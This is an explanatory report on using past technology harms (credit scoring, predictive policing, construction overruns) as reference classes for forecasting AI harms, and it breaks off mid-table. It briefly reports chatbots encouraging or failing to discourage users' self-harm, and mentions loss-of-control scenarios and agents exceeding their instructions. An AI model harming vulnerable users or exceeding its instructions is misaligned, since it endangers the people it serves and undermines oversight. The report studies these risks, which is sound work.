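# Past technology harms as reference classes for forecasting AI harms

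## Reference classes, base rates and harm trajectories

Reference class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases, called the reference class, and works out the base rate, which is the share of those cases in which a given outcome occurred. An insurer does this when it prices a young driver's policy from the accident records of other young drivers. Psychologists set out the method in the 1970s to correct over-optimistic plans, and since 2004 the British government has required local authorities to use a version of it when they ask for money to build roads and railways.

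Forecasters of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) often start by comparing it with earlier technologies. Four natural candidates are credit scoring, which rates how likely a borrower is to repay; predictive policing, which uses past records to guess where crimes will happen or who will be involved; facial recognition; and social media. All four spread widely and have a documented record of hurting people. That record does not necessarily provide a base rate for AI. Whether it does depends on what a reference class needs to work, which building projects show most clearly.

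### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguishes information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the first includes its author, style and plot, and the second includes the sales figures of other novels. People rely on the details of the case, even when they have few, and neglect how similar cases turned out. This leads to serious errors in planning. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

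Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo (1993) called forecasting from a case's details the "inside view" and forecasting from similar cases the "outside view", and both names stuck. The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's favourite example. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would take 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

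Taking the outside view does not mean throwing the details away. Kahneman and Tversky advised starting from the class average and moving towards one's own impression only as far as such impressions have proved reliable. As a formula:

forecast = class average + r × (impression − class average)

The value of r is 0 when impressions have no predictive value and 1 when they predict outcomes perfectly. A publisher whose hunches have been uncorrelated with sales should forecast the average for every book. Kahneman and Tversky suggested their procedure as a way to improve practice, but had not tested it systematically.

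### Why it works for construction

Flyvbjerg turned the idea into three steps for construction projects. The planner first finds a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to compare fairly with the new project. The planner then sets out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally places the new project within it.

The Edinburgh tram shows what happens when planners don't check a reference class. Its December 2007 business case put the cost at £498 million, including a 15% allowance for risk on construction costs. The planners believed this allowance gave them a 90% chance of staying within budget. They had arrived at it by listing what might go wrong on the project and simulating it. Official guidance available at the time drew on 46 completed rail projects, half of which had overrun by 40% or more, and one in five by more than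 57%. The tram opened in 2014, three years late and on a shortened route, at a cost of £776 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the overrun at 52% after adjusting for inflation. That is between the middle of the class and its worst fifth, so the overrun was fairly ordinary for a rail project, and anyone who had looked up the class would have expected something like it.

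Construction suits reference class forecasting for three reasons. First, it has plenty of completed cases. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest a minimum of 20 to 30, and the British figures for roads drew on 172. Second, it has one agreed outcome, final cost divided by budgeted cost, so forecasters can compare projects as different as a bridge and a tunnel by their percentage overrun. Third, the record is nearly complete. A public project has a budget when officials approve it and accounts when it ends, so the successes enter the data along with the failures. Even in construction, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding good projects with valid data the hardest and most time-consuming part of the work.

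Most records of AI harm are a poor basis for estimating base rates because the cases are few or hard to separate, people disagree about what counts as harm, and the news seldom covers systems that cause no harm.

### One system, several classes

Suppose a welfare office buys an AI system that ranks benefit claims by risk of fraud and answers claimants' questions. What is the system's reference class?

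Government computing projects have a good base rate for cost overruns. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. In the public sector, the median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average was 2.1 times the estimate because a minority of projects ran far over. Among all projects that cost more than double their estimate, overruns follow a power law with an exponent of 2.3, which means that doubling the size of the overrun cuts the number of projects beyond it by only about 60%. Actual overruns are probably worse, since the data leave out cancelled projects.

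The system is also a scoring tool, so it could wrongly refuse someone or falsely accuse them of fraud. No comparable base rate seems to exist for these errors. Computing one would require knowing how many decisions such tools make and what share are wrong, and outsiders rarely have either number.

A benefits chatbot also belongs to the reference class of chatbots. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its estimates are 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The rate is therefore 60% or 33% depending on the year, and it applies to a narrow, dangerous kind of conversation that a benefits chatbot might seldom have.

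John Venn described this reference class problem in 1876. A consumptive Englishman of fifty has a different chance of reaching sixty-one depending on whether one counts him among Englishmen of fifty or among consumptives. Any case belongs to many classes, and the data don't determine which to use. The welfare office's problem is harder than Venn's because its three classes measure different outcomes. But the choice of class would remain even if only cost mattered. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that costs averaged 2.1 times the estimate for public projects, 1.8 times for management information systems and 1.3 times for the large packages that run an organisation's core operations. A new system could plausibly belong to more than one of those groups.

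An obvious remedy is to compare the system only with past cases that share every feature that affects the outcome. This is sound, but the forecaster may not know which features those are, and requiring a match on all of them quickly shrinks the class. Kahneman and Tversky describe this trade-off in publishing, where all hardcover novels are too mixed a class, but one author's previous books may be too few to include an outcome like the next one's. For an AI system that scores welfare claims, talks to claimants and operates under a particular country's benefits law, there may be no past case that shares every relevant feature.

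The choice of reference class also leaves room for motivated reasoning. In 2005 the planners of Edinburgh's tram argued that it was "standard" civil engineering. In the government study they relied on, that class consisted of three road schemes. The starting allowance for over-optimism was 44% for standard projects and 66% for "non-standard" ones, the class in which the guidance put light rail.

When the class has shrunk to a single case, the forecaster no longer has a base rate and is arguing by analogy. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the argument is that two things are alike in known respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. "Plausibly" may mean only that the idea deserves investigation. A comparison between AI and social media can support "this could happen, and here is how it happened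 last time", but not a frequency such as "one in five overran by more than 57%", which a reference class of 46 railways supports.

The number of cases depends on what counts as one. If a whole technology, such as social media, is one case, the four technologies give only four cases, which is too few for a base rate and far short of the 20 to 30 that construction planners want. But each technology has been deployed many times, by different lenders, police forces or platforms. If someone has recorded the outcomes of those deployments, including the uneventful ones, it may be possible to calculate a base rate for that technology.

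### Exposure and harm per exposure

A base rate also assumes a reasonably stable situation, and technologies change as they spread. A rise in reported harm may mean that a product has become more dangerous, or that more people use it, or only that journalists have grown more interested. Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to pull these apart. Exposure is the opportunity for harm to occur, measured in people, decisions, miles or conversations. Harm per exposure is total harm divided by exposure, so that

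total harm = exposure × harm per exposure

The way these two quantities move over time is the harm trajectory. Comparing two periods gives four categories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
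| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Keep existing measures |

Where the data cannot settle one of the trends, the trajectory is unclassifiable.

Driverless cars in the United States are a fairly solid example. Companies reported 537 crashes involving injury or property damage to the federal regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, so the trajectory is mitigating. The crash counts come from mandatory reports, but the mileage is less certain because Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate it from industry announcements.

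They also class chatbots and self-harm as mitigating, because harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 while relevant conversations grew by a factor of 3. This result deserves much less weight. To estimate relevant conversations, they took a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and applied that share to every chatbot in the country. To estimate harm, they did the same with the proportion of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests, which was roughly 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. The fall in harm per exposure therefore depends on applying one company's test results to the whole market, and it measures undesired replies rather than injuries. Their own simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of only 59%.

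Total harm can rise even on a mitigating trajectory, as it did in both examples. The categories also don't capture changes within a period, such as a spike that comes and goes between two measurements.

Separating exposure from harm per exposure helps forecasters because a past technology may be a good guide to one and a poor guide to the other. The chatbot estimates imply that weekly American users rose from about 34 million to 243 million in two years, a sevenfold increase. If an earlier product did similar damage per user but took a decade to grow sevenfold, its record could still inform a forecast of harm per exposure, but a forecast that copied its yearly totals would be far too low.

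### Three kinds of harm

Exposure has to be exposure to something, and "AI harm" covers at least three things that people try to forecast.

One is harm from automated decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan, a stopped benefit or the arrest of an innocent person. The unit of exposure is the decision. The harm usually has an identifiable victim and an institution that acted, so in principle someone can check whether the decision was wrong. Past technologies are most useful for forecasting this kind of harm, because lenders and police forces were making such decisions with software long before current AI.

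Harm from mass use is of a different kind. Millions of people use a product, and most come to no harm, but some are worse off in ways that are hard to trace to it. Exposure could be counted in users, hours or conversations, but counting it is easier than working out what would have happened without the product. The welfare office's system could cause both kinds of harm, by wrongly flagging a claim and by giving thousands of claimants slightly bad advice, and the two would need different evidence.

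There has been no completed case of catastrophe through loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct, and even the unit of exposure is unclear. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions have little or no relevant distribution, and that experts must then rely on the details of the case. Flyvbjerg likewise concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Some researchers have instead tried to derive a probability from the whole history of invention, which is a different exercise from learning from credit scoring. Records of smaller loss-of-control events would help, but the public may not see them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, and a New York law due to take effect in January 2027, require a handful of developers to report such events but do not require public disclosure.

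### Testing the fit

Whether a past technology resembles AI closely enough to inform a forecast is a question about analogy, which philosophers of science have studied. In the 1960s, Mary Hesse distinguished between horizontal relations, which are the similarities between the two things being compared, and vertical relations, which hold within each thing, above all between its features and the outcome of interest. In 1785, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Reid's analogy had almost no vertical relations to support it, despite these similarities, since there was little reason to think that having a moon produces life.

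Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, builds on Hesse by putting the most emphasis on the vertical links. On his account, a good analogical argument must explain how the shared features led to the outcome in the past case, and there must be no critical difference that would break that connection in the new one. For example, in 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill after finding a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in part because the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. Another refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, despite the similarities, because the workman, unlike the consumer, had been able to examine the product and knew about the defects.

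Applied to a past technology and AI, these accounts suggest five questions.

1. Is the mechanism the same? If a lender's model did harm by learning from skewed records, a welfare model that learns from skewed records shares the mechanism. A chatbot that gives bad advice does not.
2. Is the outcome the same? A record of wrongful refusals can inform a forecast of wrongful refusals. It supplies no rate for deaths.
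3. Are scale and speed comparable? A mismatch spoils forecasts of total harm and of how fast it builds up, though harm per exposure may still carry over.
4. Are the same legal and market checks present? Rights of appeal, liability, regulators and a customer's freedom to go elsewhere all hold harm down. If the older technology faced them and the AI system does not, the old harm per exposure is probably too low.
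5. Is there a critical difference, one that would break the link between the cause and the outcome?

The answers to these questions do not add up to a score. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* criticizes Bartha's criteria for lacking a rule for combining them and for leaving words such as "relevant" and "critical" ambiguous. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to any scheme that weights past cases by their similarity to AI. The questions can still identify which parts of a past case's record transfer to AI.

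The fifth question risks letting the inside view back in. The Edinburgh planners believed their project was critically different because their contracts would shift risk to the builders, so they expected over-optimism in the budget to fall to almost nothing by the time they signed. They had no track record to support this, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend treating such untested claims with suspicion. A developer's claim that new safeguards make the old harms irrelevant deserves the same suspicion, as does a critic's claim that AI is too new for any comparison. With AI, though, the evidence needed to test these claims may not exist until after the harm has occurred. A forecaster without that evidence has reason to widen the range around the old base rate rather than adopt it unchanged.

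## Credit scoring

American lenders have used credit scores since 1958 to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and economists have checked the scores against the repayment records of millions of borrowers. Credit scoring is therefore probably the best candidate among past technologies for supplying base rates for automated decisions about individuals.

### How a score is built

Most scores draw on credit files, which three national agencies in the United States compile from lenders' reports on loans, card balances and missed payments. The clearest public description of the method is in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which Congress ordered from the US central bank. The model builder takes a large sample of files at two dates, usually 18 to 24 months apart, and notes who fell seriously behind in between. A statistical technique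 called logistic regression then finds which features of the earlier files best predicted the later trouble. In simplified form:

log(chance of repaying ÷ chance of default) = constant + points for each feature

A typical model uses eight to fifteen features. The builder divides each one into ranges, such as using less than half of one's credit limit or more than 90% of it, and assigns points to each range. The total is then converted to a scale, which for FICO, the best-known score, runs from 300 to 850. Payment history accounts for about 35% of FICO's predictive accuracy and the amount of debt for another 30%. About 40% of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, compared with less than 1% among those who scored 760 or more.

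### The people lenders turned away

A lender finds out whether someone repays only after lending them money. The data for the next model therefore cover only accepted applicants, and nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Statisticians call the attempt to estimate those missing outcomes reject inference.

Kreditech, a German lender, gathered direct evidence by granting 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of borrowers who had passed the lender's usual screen. Kreditech had accepted about 69% of its other applicants. If the 1,967 were typical of all applicants, the rejected 31% would have defaulted at roughly 3.2 times the rate of the accepted, since 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 3.2 is about 1.7.

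So the screen worked. But if 10% of accepted borrowers defaulted, about a third of the rejected applicants would have defaulted and two-thirds would have repaid. The lender's accounts would have no record of those two-thirds.

Statistical methods recover only a little of the missing information about rejected applicants. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi (2024) built a method that infers outcomes for some of these applicants and concluded that such methods have "modest potential". Lenders gained more from correcting their estimates of how well a model would perform on all applicants, and using the corrected estimates to choose how many people to accept raised profit by about 8%.

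Lenders can therefore count their bad loans but not their wrongful refusals, which limits what a forecaster can learn from their records. A welfare office that investigated only the claims its system flagged would have a similar gap, because it would never learn which of the other claims were fraudulent.

### From loan officers to FICO

Before credit scoring, loan officers judged applicants from experience, and some judged them by race. In the 1930s federal officials graded neighbourhoods for mortgage risk and coloured the lowest grade red on their maps. Many of the red areas were Black neighbourhoods. Refusing loans by area became known as "redlining" after these maps. Congress banned racial discrimination in home lending in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

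Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial scoring system in 1958 for a finance company in St. Louis. For the next two decades lenders mostly built models from their own customers' records, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used them. In 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which restricts who may see a credit file and lets people dispute what is in it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and a 1976 amendment added race, religion, national origin and age.

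General-purpose scores, which are based on a national sample of credit files instead of one lender's customers, became widely available in the late 1980s. Fair and Isaac's company released its general-purpose FICO score in 1989. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, recommended using scores for the loans they bought. By 2007 Fair and Isaac's company estimated that FICO scores were used in more than 10 billion decisions a year and over 75% of new mortgages.

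The main anti-discrimination law came 15 years before the general-purpose FICO score, though 16 years after credit scoring began. Congress was mostly concerned with human lenders, but the law covered scores too.

### Errors in the files

The closest thing to a true base rate in this record is for errors in credit files. For a study completed in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public in demographics and credit scores. Study staff reviewed 2,968 credit reports with them and helped them dispute possible errors, and the Fair Isaac Corporation recalculated their scores.

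One in four people found an error in their credit reports that might affect their score, and one in five had an error that a credit reporting agency then corrected. About one in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. The FTC concluded that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance.

Unlike a collection of complaints, this sample included people with no errors in their files, so its percentages can be used to estimate how common errors are. They still miss errors that people did not recognise, or had no reason to dispute because the errors made their credit look better. The count of corrections also leaves out any mistakes the agencies did not admit. In a follow-up, the FTC found that most people with unresolved disputes still believed their report was wrong.

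### Unequal scores

Racial gaps took longer to measure, partly because federal law generally stops lenders from recording an applicant's race except for mortgages. To obtain data on race for its 2007 study, the Federal Reserve matched 301,536 anonymous credit files to Social Security records. On a scale where the median person scores 50, Asian Americans averaged 54.8, non-Hispanic white people 54.0, Hispanic people 38.2 and Black people 25.6. Differences in age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood, including estimated income, accounted for more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people.

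The economists tested whether features of the credit files were standing in for race by rebuilding their model using people of a single race. Scores barely changed. Black borrowers also fell behind more often than other borrowers with the same score, so the scores did not on average understate how well Black borrowers would repay. Recent immigrants, however, repaid better than their scores predicted. Their short credit files resembled those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably.

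This evidence doesn't settle whether the scores were fair, because an unfair score, unlike a cost overrun, has no agreed definition. When two groups default at different rates, a scoring system that is accurate on average for both will usually still give reliable borrowers in the group with more defaults lower scores than reliable borrowers in the other group. A comparison of people with equal scores may therefore show no harm to Black borrowers even when a comparison of people who always paid may show considerable harm.

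Scores can also be less precise for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million people to mortgage records. They used two methods to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. In the first, they looked at the applicants' other debts, such as car loans. In the second, they used evidence on applicants near the cut-off from periods just before regulators examine banks' service to local communities, when banks lend more freely.

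With the first method, they found scores 7% to 9% less predictive for minority or low-income applicants. They measured this as the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Building a separate model for each group hardly helped. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults, explained about half of the gap in precision. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise across groups cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Thin files also tend to create a feedback loop, because a person whom lenders refuse has less chance to build up a record.

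### Prices and newer models

A biased loan officer or model can overcharge people who do get loans. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied mortgages where someone other than the lender bears most of the default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for example, guarantee loans for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. If two borrowers match on both, credit risk gives the lender little reason to charge one of them more.

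Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. Online lenders that used algorithms instead of loan officers had gaps similar to other lenders' on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps on some loans that the Federal Housing Administration insured. One possible reason the gaps persisted is that lenders can use software, as they use salespeople, to charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around.

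More powerful models may benefit some groups more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares mortgage default predictions from traditional statistics with those from machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers report that machine learning rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the traditional method did, against about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The gain in accuracy would probably raise approvals in every group, but they also found that average loan prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These results are predictions from old loans, and the study did not observe lenders using such models.

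*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online platform that used machine learning. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less profit than loans to other groups, which suggests that the platform was more lenient with those borrowers. Average profits are an imperfect test, since they can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone, and refused applicants produced no profits to compare. Still, a forecaster can't assume that every lending algorithm is biased in the same direction, even within one country and one industry.

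### The people without a score

In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for household finance, estimated that 11.0% of American adults, or 25.9 million people, had no credit record in 2010. Researchers and campaigners cited the figure widely. Ten years later the bureau cut the estimate to 5.8%, or 13.5 million. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) explains that the original data had left out files containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

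Most of those people moved into the category of adults whose file is too thin or too old to score. The share of adults without a score, whether they had no file or one that couldn't be scored, fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. The American Banker headline *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* is therefore right about missing files but misleading about access to credit, since a lender that relies on scores can't rate either group.

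The correction also changes the trend. With the same method in both years, the problem shrank by about half between 2010 and 2020, whereas comparing the old 2010 figure of 11.0% with the 2020 figure of 2.7% would suggest a fall of three-quarters. The number of adults without a score fell from about 43 million to about 32 million over the decade, even as the adult population grew. This is a mitigating trajectory, in the terms used for driverless cars, though lacking a score only creates an opportunity for harm and does not mean that a loan was refused.

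### Discrimination law in 2026

Lenders generally leave race out of their models because the law requires it, so most disputes about algorithms concern disparate impact, the legal idea that a rule applied to everyone can still discriminate if it harms a protected group more without sufficient business reason. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act included a test of this kind from 1977 until 2026. Unequal scores alone were never unlawful under that test. A statistically sound model usually had a business justification, so the lender was at risk mainly if another model could have worked as well with less effect on the protected group.

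On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the test, effective 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the proposal drew about 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed. The bureau argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and that this phrase does not refer to a practice's effects. The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged (KPMG, 2026), so mortgage lenders in particular still face other limits. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig consider it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026), and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* anticipated lawsuits that could take years.

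Almost all the studies of harm above use data from before the change. If the federal test was restraining lenders, those studies could understate future harm from the same kind of model.

### Scores compared with loan officers

Defenders of credit scoring argue that it should be compared with the loan officers it replaced. In one experiment that the Federal Reserve describes, a large card issuer's scoring system approved 15% more applicants than human judgment did, and the default rate after two years was 11% lower. Freddie Mac's automated system approved more mortgages than human underwriters did when both assessed the same applications. Between 1983 and 2004, the share of families with some debt rose in nearly every group, and cheap scoring made it practical to offer small loans and credit cards to millions of people.

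Much of this evidence comes from companies that built or used scoring systems and kept their data private. Over the same years, states relaxed their caps on interest rates, banks expanded across state lines and computing became cheaper, and the Federal Reserve could not separate the effect of scoring from these changes. Its survey data also didn't show that scoring had helped excluded groups catch up, as gaps in borrowing mostly changed little or widened. More borrowing isn't always a benefit either, especially for people who take on expensive debt they can't repay.

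Credit scoring probably widened access to credit, but there is little evidence that it made access more equal. A forecast of AI harm also has to specify how it compares the system with earlier practice, because an AI system may wrongly refuse many people even if the officials it replaced would have wrongly refused more.

### How well the case fits AI

On the fit test, credit scoring is close to AI systems that rank job applicants, tenants or benefit claimants. Those systems also learn from the recorded outcomes of people who were previously selected, and the main harm is again a wrongful refusal or a worse offer. The FTC's error rates and Blattner and Nelson's gap in precision are reasonable starting points for an AI lending model that uses the same American credit files, but not for a hiring model, because the data and outcomes differ. For hiring models, the record supports a weaker expectation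 that predictions will be least reliable for people with the least data.

The systems in this group may also differ critically in how their errors get corrected. A lender that accepts the wrong people loses money within a couple of years, so it has a reason to fix its model. An employer may never find out that a ranking tool is poor, and a welfare office that stops payments to an eligible family may even save money. Borrowers have also had a legal right to dispute their files since before most large lenders adopted scoring. An AI system without these checks could well do more harm per decision.

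General-purpose agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software or making purchases, are much less like credit scoring. A credit score is one number with one purpose, and it can't take actions. The record of credit scoring is no help in forecasting loss of control or how often an agent will exceed its instructions.

### Dates and victims

Credit scoring was common among large lenders by the end of the 1970s, and general-purpose scores spread through mortgage lending from the mid-1990s. The other dates depend on which harm is being considered.

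| Harm | First warning | First binding remedy | First thorough national measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in credit files | 1968, in congressional hearings on credit bureaus | 1970 | 2012 |
| Unequal scores and prices | 1977 at the latest, in the disparate-impact test | 1974, extended to race in 1976 | 2007 |
| No usable score | 2007 at the latest, in the Federal Reserve's report | None, since reporting to the agencies is voluntary | 2015, corrected in 2025 |

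The second remedy predates the warning because Congress was responding to discrimination by people, so the case is a poor guide to how long lawmakers take to respond to a harm that a new technology creates.

Errors in credit files affected people throughout the population. Low scores and high prices most affected Black and Hispanic borrowers, while thin or missing files most affected young adults, recent immigrants and people with little mainstream credit. Lenders lost money on loans that went bad and tracked them carefully, but no national count exists of wrongful refusals, which harmed applicants instead.

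## Predictive policing

Police never learn about much of the crime on streets they don't patrol, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Predictive policing software is trained on the incomplete records that result, and when police act on its forecasts, they affect which crimes are recorded next.

### Forecasts of places and forecasts of people

Place-based software picks out small areas for extra patrols. The best-known American product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California around 2010. It divided a city into boxes about 150 metres across and ranked them by expected crime. Its model came from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely:

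predicted crime rate in a box = usual rate + a boost from each recent crime there

Each boost fades exponentially. The software uses the past year's records to estimate how fast the boosts fade and how many further crimes each crime sets off on average. It uses no data on race or individual residents.

Person-based software scores individuals instead. Chicago's police began building their Strategic Subject List in 2012 to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. An early version used only two inputs. The first was how many of the people arrested with someone had later become homicide victims, and the second was the number of homicide victims among people arrested with those associates.

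Wrong forecasts about people can be more intrusive than wrong forecasts about places, because they can bring police to someone's door rather than send a patrol car to a quiet street. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) opens with the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man in Chicago with no violent record, whom a police commander visited unannounced in late 2013 to warn him against committing further crimes. Even an accurate score is a weak guide to what one person will do. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood's *Predictions put into practice* (2016) points out that someone at "very high risk" for homicide might have a risk of 1% a year.

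### How patrols shape the record

The comparison with earthquakes fails in data collection. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas police are not everywhere. This can create a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. In its model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The neighbourhood with more recorded crime gets more visits, and only visits produce new records.

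Suppose the officer finds a crime on 20% of visits to A and 30% of visits to B. B then has 60% of the crime and, on the standard that Ensign and colleagues use, should get 60% of the patrols. Suppose also that the record starts out correct, with 40 balls for A and 60 for B. On average, rounds of 100 patrols would go like this:

| Round | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of the record afterwards |
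|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 61.9% |
| 2 | 38.1 | 61.9 | 7.6 | 18.6 | 63.5% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 63.5 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 64.8% |

The record gets worse because B's higher crime rate both attracts more patrols to B and makes each of those patrols more likely to find something. B's share reaches 70% after ten rounds and about 83% after a hundred, and eventually the officer almost never visits A.

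Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens even if the two rates are 10% and 11%, but their proof concerns where the process ends up, and with rates that close it would get there very slowly. Starting from 50 balls each, B would need about 100,000 recorded crimes before it had twice as many as A. Software that discards old crimes, as PredPol did after a year, drifts faster because each newly found crime makes up a larger share of the record.

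If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, a record that starts at 60 to 40 stays there on average, however much data the police collect.

Calls from residents weaken the loop, since they also come from places without patrols. If these reports are accurate and count as much as the crimes that patrols find, the model's formula gives B about 65% of patrols in the example above, instead of the correct 60%. The loop should therefore matter most for offences such as drug possession, which usually have no victim to report them, and less for burglary. The benefit of calls depends on residents reporting crime at similar rates everywhere. In a simulation of Bogotá, unequal reporting alone was enough to bias forecasts.

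The proposed correction is for the software to discard a share of the crimes that patrols find, with a larger share discarded in neighbourhoods that police visit more often. In the first round above, B received 60% of the patrols, so the software would discard 60% of the 18 crimes found there and 40% of the 8 found in A. That leaves 7.2 crimes in B and 4.8 in A, which matches the true ratio of 60 to 40.

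When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol, its forecasts stayed close to the right ratio, although they were still noisy. The correction only filters the incoming data, so a police force could use it without changing PredPol's code. But it assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, so it won't remove the bias that arises if they search people more aggressively in one neighbourhood.

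### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

Lum and Isaac ran Oakland's drug-crime records through PredPol's published algorithm and compared the forecasts with estimates of drug use from public health surveys. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulated police found extra crime in the places they visited, the algorithm recommended those places even more strongly.

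Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data, which show how far records can diverge from behaviour. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times higher in the first area.

The study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The Markup (2021), a nonprofit newsroom, notes that independent reviews were rare because the companies hadn't released their raw data. PredPol also mainly forecast property crime, whereas about 65% of the Oakland incidents involved drug possession, for which the feedback loop should be unusually strong. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, replies that the reinforcement occurs whether or not the drug-use estimates are right. That is true, but its strength still depends on the type of crime.

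The Oakland study also did not establish whether the software is worse than what police would do without it. Police forces already practised hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where recorded crime has clustered. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's model with two hot-spot maps of Baltimore, one based on the past month of crime and one on the past year.

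The simulation covered 300 days and used the city's real crime records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, and detected crimes fed into the next day's forecast. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest racial gap, measured by how closely patrols matched crime in Black and White neighbourhoods. Its fairness advantage was modest. In checks with several reporting rates, its racial gap was on average about 5% smaller than the one-month map's and 10% smaller than the one-year map's.

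The trends were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows the number of scenarios, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
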